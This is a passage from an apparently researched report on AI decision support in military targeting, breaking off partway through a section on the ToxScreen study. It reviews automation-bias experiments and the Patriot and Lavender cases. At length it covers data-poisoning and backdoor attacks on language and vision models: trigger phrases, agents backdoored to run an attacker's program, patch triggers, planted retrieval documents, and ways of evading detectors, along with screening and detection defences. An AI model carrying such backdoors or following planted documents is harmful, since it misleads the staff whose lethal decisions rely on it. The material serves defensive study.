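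The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Its value as a safeguard is limited, because a reviewer who trusts all software less will reject good recommendations along with bad ones. The comparison was also between advice from human officers and advice from a machine, so participants who accepted too much from the officers and slightly less from the machine would still have shown aversion. A reader commenting on Schneier's (2026) post *AI for Military Support* wondered whether people behave differently when they know that researchers are watching.

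*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring whether people catch errors. In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

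| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

In the paper's summary statistics, the overall switching rates are higher, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated trust, and suggest that military education may partly explain this.

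The practice scores suggest that the cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at the task. With two possible answers, a score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend their answer against contrary advice, but a cadet who could recognise the aircraft had a reason to do so. If this explanation is right, training reviewers to read imagery could matter more than teaching them about AI.

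The cadets followed advisers labelled "extensively tested" nearly twice as often as untested ones. That is sensible when the label is informative, but the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the tested advisers in this experiment were no more accurate. If a model had passed its tests and still had a hidden fault, the same habit would make reviewers more likely to accept its errors.

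The task was also easier than reviewing in a targeting cell would be. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, while an analyst using Maven usually sees the yellow box and the label first. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Wrong advice was common, too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a real system is wrong once in a hundred times, its reviewers will get much less practice at disagreeing with it.

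This experiment also measured only one of the two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they act on bad advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning, as apparently happened at Minab. An article in War on the Rocks raises the same concern as Rosen and Anderson-Samways, that a system can narrow the options before a commander sees them. The experiment could not test this either, because the cadets judged one aircraft at a time.

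An earlier survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, suggests that aversion to AI is strongest among people who know least about it, and that people who know a little tend to trust it too much. This excess trust levels off among those who know more. A short introductory course could therefore leave reviewers worse off than no course, although nobody seems to have tested this in a targeting staff.

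### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky by radar and classifies them with software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that training had focused more on recognising threats than on recognising false alarms. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system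 had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

The crew that hit the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but were poorly placed to review the system's output. They had a minute to decide and almost no second source to check the output against. Their training inclined them towards the wrong decision, and they believed that the object might be about to kill them. Requiring another soldier to approve the shot would have changed nothing if that soldier had the same screen.

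Unlike a Patriot crew, staff choosing fixed targets aren't reviewing something that may be diving at them, so their commanders set most of the time pressure. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could find the faulty criteria. Newer systems are "trained, not programmed", as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts it, so an investigator may not find one faulty rule to correct.

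### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, Israel has used Lavender to nominate people as targets and a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine* in 2024.

According to those officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that it was right about a person's affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved it for wide use. After that, the officers said, a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

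If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the mistake only if the person was a woman. A man with the same name as a fighter, or with a second-hand phone, would pass. Spending two minutes on the same check would have made no difference, because the reviewer needed to look at the evidence of affiliation.

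The army could have done a fuller review. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and about 8,900 hours at 14 minutes each, the figure for ten review lines. Working eight hours a day, 37 people could finish the longer review in a month. That is not much work for an army at war that expects to kill the people on the list. If the officers' account is accurate, the short review was more a choice about priorities than a limit of the technology.

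The Israeli military disputes the account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the system's results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, a commander who lowers the threshold adds many names with weaker evidence, and to notice this, a reviewer would need to see both the threshold and the evidence. Israel has published no records showing how long reviews took or how many names reviewers rejected.

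The reports are hard to reconcile with the aversion that Israeli personnel showed in the experiment, as the same reader of Schneier's post noticed. The experiment and the reports may involve different situations. The participants considered individual strikes and were shown the collateral damage, while the officers described working through a long list from a system that their superiors had already approved.

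Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about automation bias. In an illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, leaving the same staff about one 180th of the time to review each target. Even perfect reviews would leave a problem, because confirming that each target is lawful does not settle whether to strike them all. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything.

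### When two checks are better than one

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that, ideally, staff could leave technical details to the system and spend more time on the law.

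The earlier test scores for Maven show how much a second check could add, and how easily a staff could lose the benefit. Analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps identified 84 per cent of objects correctly and Maven about 60 per cent. Treat these as the shares of real targets that each finds, and suppose that their misses are unrelated:

share that both miss = 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064

Together, the analysts and Maven would find about 94 per cent of the objects, as long as someone followed up everything that either of them found. If Maven found only objects that the analysts would have found anyway, the figure would stay at the analysts' own 84 per cent. If the analysts accepted Maven's answer, it would fall to 60 per cent. Following up everything also means more false alarms to clear, which uses up review time.

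Results from experiments outside the military are mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to improve on the better performer when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI. This weakens the case for human approval as a safeguard, because reviewers would add least where the software outperformed them. An army may still have reason to keep them, since a system with a high average score can make rare errors that a person would recognise at once.

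Armed forces could measure how often their reviewers catch errors by adding known bad targets to the list during exercises. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners report. If military reviewers stopped 40 out of 50 bad targets, the catch rate would be 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a figure for Maven's users. A reviewer who reliably spots a mislabelled lorry might still approve the school at Minab, so the planted errors would have to include outdated records with correct coordinates and a tidy summary.

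## How much data an attacker must poison, and whether it can be screened out

Armed forces could test their reviewers by planting bad targets in an exercise, but an enemy would plant errors that reviewers are likely to pass, preferably before the system reached the reviewers. How serious this threat is depends on how much data the enemy must corrupt, what access that requires, and whether screening would detect the corruption. Researchers have studied all three questions, mostly on civilian models, and their figures for the amount of data range from 250 documents to 40 per cent of a collection.

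### Three ways in

Much of the text that a language model first learns from, in a stage called pretraining, comes from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker needs no access to the developer, but has no say in which pages the developer keeps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in the comment sections of web pages would reach a training set. They worked on stored copies of pages, to avoid harming live sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the usual quality filters:

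0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try planting text on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting could achieve. Text planted in advertisements would probably not reach the training set, because the crawlers that collect web pages do not save it.

Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, which outside contractors often supply. An attacker would have to infiltrate a contractor or corrupt a collection that the contractor reuses. Researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied the practicality of poisoning the web, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Military vision models have a similar weakness. Researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO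 point out that developers increasingly start from public image collections and ready-made models, because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025, *AutoDetect*).

The third method is to plant false reports in the records that a trained system consults. A false report affects only the answers that draw on it, but it takes effect at once, without retraining. The attacker needs a way to plant it, such as a double agent, a phone left to be captured, or a public post that analysts are likely to collect.

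What the attacker wants also matters. Some poisoning simply makes a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and training length. If a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage, and if a were 2, it would cut the damage to a quarter. Either way, a fixed amount of poison does less harm in a larger training set. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, and its success seems to depend much less on the poisoned share.

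### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. As is usual, they trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

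With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked in models of every size, but with 100 it did not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035 per cent, more than 20 times higher, and the attack worked about equally well. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

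If this holds for larger models, developers can't dilute the poison by collecting more text, and a bigger collection gives an attacker more places to leave it. But gibberish would be of limited use against a targeting staff, because they would notice it immediately. A plausible wrong answer would be more useful to an enemy, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned text. They also left open whether a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

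Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned data was designed to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name.

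The backdoor survived, and in the largest model 92.7 per cent of the triggered requests produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. This measure is generous, since a model that produced the command on only 8 per cent of tries could reach the same score, but an attacker may need only one success. The ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general ability tests, against 58.3 per cent for clean ones, and never produced the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks.

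An ordinary-looking trigger is a particular problem for a military network that outsiders can't reach. If the trigger is something the staff already type, such as the name of a base, the attacker doesn't have to get a strange phrase onto the network. The harmful command in this experiment would fail without an internet connection, but a planted misjudgement about the base would not need one.

The experiment also shows that the figure of 250 does not hold in every case. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training set, about 500,000 documents, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared for 10.5 per cent of requests. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the same trigger worked for 1.4 per cent, though they made only one training run at that level. They did not try the file-path trigger with fewer than 500,000 documents.

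It is also unclear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a general preference for one company over its rival. About 40 per cent of the effect remained after instruction training in a model of 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent in one of 709 million. Unlike the action Hu and colleagues planted, this mild bias had no trigger and affected many more of the model's answers, so clean training may overwrite it more easily.

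### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tried to poison a military vision model. They gathered 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used some of them to fine-tune two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10. They placed a small coloured patch in a corner of some training images and changed the labels to "military truck". An enemy who did this could later attach such a patch to a tank or a building. The table gives the range of results across nine patch sizes. Ordinary performance is the F1 score on clean images, which falls when a model misses objects of a class or wrongly assigns others to it.

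| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success rate | Ordinary performance (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |

The attacker's best result, 52.2 per cent, came from a YOLOv3 model whose F1 score had fallen from 94.2 to 71.5. A buyer who tested that model on correctly labelled images would probably have rejected it.

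Even these success rates may overstate how well the attack worked. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors often misidentified vehicles as trucks at a similar or higher rate when there was no patch in the picture. The detectors had learned from hundreds of wrong labels that tanks and cars are sometimes trucks, and it isn't clear how much they had learned about the patch. If they had learned little about it, the poisoning had mostly degraded the model without giving it a working backdoor.

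### Why the two results are hard to compare

The two attacks used similar numbers of poisoned items, so the contrast between 0.00016 per cent and 20 per cent is misleading. Twenty per cent of the detector's 1,456 images is 291, and the true number was lower because the researchers kept some images for testing. The attack on the detector did much worse than the one by Souly and colleagues, even though its poisoned share was more than 100,000 times higher. Several differences could explain this.

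| | Souly and colleagues | Liezenga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Language models trained from scratch | Ready-made vision models, fine-tuned |
| Training data | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Part of a 1,456-image collection |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a phrase | A wrong label when a patch is present |
| Labels | None to falsify | Changed to "military truck" |
| Sign of success | A sharp rise in the perplexity of the model's output | Share of patched test images misclassified |

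The labels may matter most. When a model is trained to produce gibberish after a phrase found almost nowhere else, nothing in the clean text conflicts with that training. But a picture of a tank labelled "truck" conflicts with every correctly labelled tank in the collection, and the model can end up confusing tanks with trucks in general. A detector also has to find each object before naming it, and the patch was in a corner of the picture, not on the vehicle.

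Other experiments show that vision models can be much easier to poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested four backdoor attacks on a standard collection of 50,000 small everyday images. Each attack altered 500 images, or 1 per cent, and left every label correct. Without a defence, the backdoors worked on 90 to 94 per cent of images containing the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 95 per cent. These models only had to give each image a single label, which is simpler than detection. Liezenga and colleagues warn that if attackers adapted such methods to detectors, the risk would be much greater than they measured.

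The TNO study used a dataset of only one size, so it can't show whether poisoning a military detector depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. If an armed force has 100,000 training images, an attacker might need only a few hundred poisoned images if the number matters, but 20,000 or more if the share does. The study's images were also mostly taken from the ground, whereas much targeting relies on images from above. The researchers added the patches digitally, and nobody knows whether a printed patch on a muddy vehicle would have the same effect.

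The main gap in the evidence on language models is scale. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion. Commercial models are far larger, and neither study tested any military task.

### Screening the training images

People are poor at spotting poisoned images when the attack alters the picture slightly but leaves the label correct. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86 per cent of those poisoned in this way.

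Liezenga and colleagues built an automatic scan, AutoDetect, to find patches. It relies on an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from ordinary photographs, so it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and a strange patch badly. The scan has four steps:

1. The autoencoder rebuilds the image, and the program measures the error at each pixel.
2. The program averages the error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, in an image of 320 by 320.
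3. It compares the worst square with the errors found in a small set of images known to be clean.
4. It flags the image if that square is worse than a chosen proportion of the clean ones, such as 95 per cent.

AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the same images, PAD, a method for locating patches, scored 0.902, and PaDiM, a method from factory inspection, scored 0.538. TRACE, the strongest of the other methods on everyday photographs, has no score on the military images.

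The share of poisoned images that the scan catches depends on where the user sets the threshold, so a score of 0.941 does not mean that it catches 94 per cent of them. Half of the images in the test were also poisoned, which would be very unusual in practice. In an invented example, a threshold catches 90 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 images with 300 poisoned, the scan would flag 270 poisoned images and 9,970 clean ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of the flagged images would be poisoned.

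That result would be terrible for a targeting system but might be acceptable here, since the developer could discard all 10,240 flagged images. That would leave thirty poisoned images, perhaps too few for the attack to work. The developer would also lose a tenth of the data, possibly the most useful tenth, because a scan that looks for pictures an autoencoder can't rebuild may well discard images of unusual camouflage and rare vehicles along with the patched ones.

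AutoDetect has a more serious weakness with small patches. On everyday photographs, its score for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels was 0.503, no better than guessing, and shrinking the squares to match raised it only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches affect a model enough to matter. But in their experiments, a 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate at 30 per cent poisoning (39.4 per cent), although the false labels may account for much of that. They also don't expect the scan to work well on poisoning that uses no patch. The scan needs some images already verified as clean. For the military set, that meant 99 images, few enough to check by hand if the poison is visible.

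SAGE, the newer method that Han and colleagues propose, needs only 22 checked images. Two are clean examples from each of ten categories, and the other two are confirmed poisons. For every other image in the collection, the program takes a weighted vote among the 22:

score = (sum of the weights of the poisoned examples) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

An example's weight increases with its similarity to the image, and the program discards any image that scores 0.5 or more. Han and colleagues first tried SAGE against attacks meant to make a model misclassify one particular picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and discarded no more than 2 per cent of the collection. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. In the hardest of these tests, an older method, EPIC, found fewer than 100 of the 500 and discarded about 40 per cent of the collection.

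SAGE did less well against backdoors, cutting their success rates from 90 per cent or more to between 13 and 46 per cent, depending on the attack. A method called FLARE cut them to 10 per cent or less, but models trained on the data it had cleaned were right only about half the time on ordinary pictures.

SAGE also requires two confirmed poisoned samples, so it is better suited to cleaning a dataset after a developer has discovered poisoning than to detecting it in the first place. Nobody appears to have tried it on military images.

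### Screening text

Poisoned text can be as hard to recognise as a slightly altered picture. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software repair, so there was no unusual formatting or characters for a filter to detect. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. That may be too pessimistic when an attacker has planted only just enough documents for the attack to work. A filter that removed 90 per cent of 250 documents would leave 25, and in Souly and colleagues' tests even 100 were too few. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500 documents, so that 250 would remain.

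Some developers use one model to rewrite web text before training another on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. It is therefore less effective against false claims, which would be more useful than gibberish for deceiving a military staff.

Hu and colleagues see more promise in watching what a finished system does, for example by checking each command before it runs. This suits software that acts on a computer, but the harmful output of a decision-support system might be the words "civilian lorry", which look the same whether they are right or wrong. Developers can also inspect the finished model for signs of a backdoor, which is a separate problem from screening the data.

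### Planted documents in the records a system consults

A system that looks things up to answer a question retrieves a few documents that seem relevant and writes its answer from them. An attacker who can add documents to the collection only needs to get poisoned ones retrieved, not to poison a fixed share of the collection.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, tested this with 100 questions from each of three public question sets. The system retrieved five documents per question, and the attackers planted up to five that supported the same wrong answer. These are the attack success rates for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two of the sets, without a defence and with the one that Wei and colleagues designed:

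| Planted documents per question | HotpotQA, no defence | HotpotQA, ShieldRAG | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9% | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% | 32% | 3% |
| 3 | 64% | 10% | 41% | 5% |
| 5 | 88% | 14% | 64% | 5% |

A single planted document changed the answers to between a fifth and a third of the questions. Using a more capable model did not prevent this. With five documents produced by one particularly effective method, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 98 per cent of the HotpotQA questions.

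ShieldRAG discards documents whose wording matches the question suspiciously closely or hardly at all. It gets a provisional answer from each remaining document, looks for further evidence on each answer in documents it has not yet used, and has the model weigh that evidence against what it learned in training. This works quite well, but less well against attackers who know the filter's thresholds. In another test on HotpotQA, such attackers could rewrite their documents up to ten times per question, and their success rate rose from 20 to 27 per cent.

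The defence would probably be weaker on military records. GPT-4o could answer 82 to 94 per cent of these public questions correctly without any documents, so a planted document often contradicted what it had learned in training. A model's training would not cover a fact such as who rents a particular shed. When the researchers removed the step that asks the model for its own knowledge, the attack's success rate with five planted documents on HotpotQA rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Even without that step, the model could still use its general knowledge, which it could not do for a question about the shed.

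In other ways a military document store might be harder to attack. The attackers in these experiments could write to the files and knew each question in advance. Outsiders can't normally add to classified records, although a staff's questions about a known base are fairly predictable. The number of genuine documents probably matters too. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a test by J. Lin in which attacks became less successful as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. A large store may still not help much if it holds only two reports on the site in question.

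Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested whether adding a second database protects against poisoning. The European Defence Fund supported the work, and one researcher is at the defence company Thales, but this study also used public questions. Across 432 configurations, adding a clean second database lowered the attack success rate by about 4 percentage points on average. If the second database contained the same poison, the rate rose again by about 6 points, leaving the system slightly worse off than with one database. If staff filled a new target database by copying the old one, the new database would give no protection against an entry planted in the old one.

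The choice of language model made a bigger difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the planted documents about 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It also declined to answer less often, so users might well prefer the model that was easier to deceive in these tests.

### Documented attempts

There is no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned military decision-support system. The closest real events are the civilian cases Hershkovitz describes, such as the corruption of a Microsoft chatbot.

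Other well-known examples are demonstrations by researchers. Han and colleagues describe work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have bought expired web addresses listed in LAION-400M, a public index of about 400 million images, and so controlled 0.01 per cent of the collection, or around 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues did not report that anyone had done this.

In their training experiments, Souly, Hu, Liezenga, Han and their colleagues put the poison into the data themselves, so their success rates don't account for the chance that an attacker's poison never reaches the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated that chance for comments on the public web, but no comparable public estimate exists for a defence contractor's image collection or a classified archive.

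## Whether a trained model can be shown to be free of backdoors

Screening training data only helps someone who has the data. A military buyer often receives only the finished model, which is a file of millions or billions of numbers called weights. The seller may keep the training data secret, or may not know what was in it because the seller started from another company's model. The buyer can run the model on test images, but a well-made backdoor does not affect ordinary test scores, so the remaining option is to inspect the model itself.

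IARPA's TrojAI programme on backdoors started from this position and ran for about four years from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), published in January, presents its final findings. In each round, test teams trained a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams built detectors from labelled examples, of which they had many in early rounds but fewer later, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. The rounds began with image classifiers and reached language models in 2024. Two approaches to detection emerged.

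### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model on any input. It has four steps:

1. The analyst collects models of the same design, some known to be clean and some known to have backdoors.
2. A program summarises the weights in each layer of each model, for example by their largest value, their average and how they vary together.
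3. A simple classifier learns which summaries go with backdoors.
4. The analyst calculates the same summaries for the suspect model and gives them to the classifier.

This is fast, and it worked best on small models for which the teams had good reference collections. In large models the traces were too faint to stand out. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A small network needs nearly all its weights for a hard task, so a planted behaviour disturbs them noticeably. When the network is large and the task is easy, the backdoor can spread across the many weights that the task hardly uses.

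The method also works better if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known public model, because the analyst can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. But a buyer of a new military detector would first have to train a reference collection of models, including some with the kinds of backdoor an enemy might use.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Suppose the buyer suspects that some pattern makes a vision model label launchers as civilian lorries:

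1. The program puts the same random patch on a set of clean launcher pictures.
2. It calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the score for "lorry". These values are the gradient.
3. It changes the patch in the direction that raises the score, while keeping the patch small, and repeats this many times.
4. It does the same for other pairs of labels.
5. If one small patch turns nearly every launcher into a lorry, and other pairs need much larger patches, the model is suspect.

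The search can be slow because a model with 20 labels has 380 ordered pairs of labels, and an object detector also has many possible positions for each object. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising pairs and positions early.

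Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table gives the best score Reese and colleagues list for it in seven of the rounds. As with AutoDetect, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1.

| Models in the round | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
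| Object detectors, one data set | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, several data sets | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Agents that play a simple game | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The method relies on the trigger being small and always the same. It can fail if several triggers lead to the same label, or if the trigger looks like normal content. An attacker can also train the model to evade it. One of the programme's own teams found a way to plant backdoors that gradient searches missed but worked as well as before.

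### Why good detectors transfer poorly

A detector that worked on one kind of model often failed on another. In images, a program can search for a backdoor's trigger by making a pixel slightly brighter and checking whether that brings it closer, but it can't change "lorry" into "launcher" in small steps. Teams that moved from images to text had to search over adjustable mixtures of words and then convert the results back to real words.

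Detectors also overfitted to the models in a particular TrojAI round. Reese and colleagues found them extremely sensitive to details such as how long the developers had trained a model and what the trigger looked like. A high score in one round therefore doesn't show how well the same detector would do on a contractor's new model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that a buyer should use detectors from more than one team.

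The perfect score on language models should be interpreted with the most caution. The winning method, BAIT, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence after many unrelated prompts. This works when the planted reply is a fixed text, as it was in that round. If a backdoor made a model play down a threat in different words each time, there would be no such sentence to find. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger models among the subjects the programme did not cover.

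They call the position on today's large language models a "security crisis". Part of the problem is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces, the size of one widely used older model's, the number of five-piece phrases is

30,522^5 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22

A computer that tried a million candidate trigger phrases a second would need more than 800 million years to try them all. A trigger may also be something other than a phrase. Researchers have planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, or to the course of a conversation.

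### Natural trojans

Some clean models have weaknesses that behave much like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans", or natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid implying intent. These weaknesses arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass.

One of their examples is a model that sorts overhead images by type of facility. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to associate pitches with schools. The association is reasonable, and a pitch was among the signs that the site at Minab had become a school. But the model may then label a base with a pitch as a school. An enemy who noticed this could hide a base by building a pitch on it, and would then have a working trigger without tampering with the model.

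The programme's researchers looked for such weaknesses in a model trained on a public collection of more than a million satellite images, and found two patterns that nobody had planted. The model's error rate on military facilities differed sharply between images taken from eight to nine o'clock and those taken at other times. It also made significantly fewer errors on military facilities in a band of longitudes that includes Iraq and most of Iran. The researchers tried many time windows and bands and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the differences, and they describe the work as exploratory.

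Natural trojans may also cause false alarms. In most rounds the researchers examined, at least half the teams wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. Developers had often trained these models to resist manipulated inputs, and that training may make a clean model look backdoored. The researchers did not establish whether the flagged models had exploitable shortcuts.

The strength of a trigger helps somewhat to distinguish an accident from sabotage. In a test on models that classify traffic signs, researchers searched for patches of the same size and position as the planted triggers. Excluding rediscovered planted triggers, no patch worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. An arbitrary pattern is also more suspicious than a football pitch, because ordinary pictures contain nothing that would lead a model to associate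 such a pattern with a label.

Neither clue is conclusive. An attacker can choose an everyday object, such as a red car, as the trigger and change only the labels of some pictures that already contain one. The finished model would then look as if it had learned a bad shortcut by itself. Whether the cause is sabotage or an accident, a commander's immediate remedy is to stop relying on the model for that kind of scene. The difference matters afterwards, because sabotage would also cast doubt on everything else from the same source.

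### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (July 2026) tested how well a defender could find triggers in language models under more realistic conditions. They built about 800 backdoored models from six public models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. Others made it call a dangerous message safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person.

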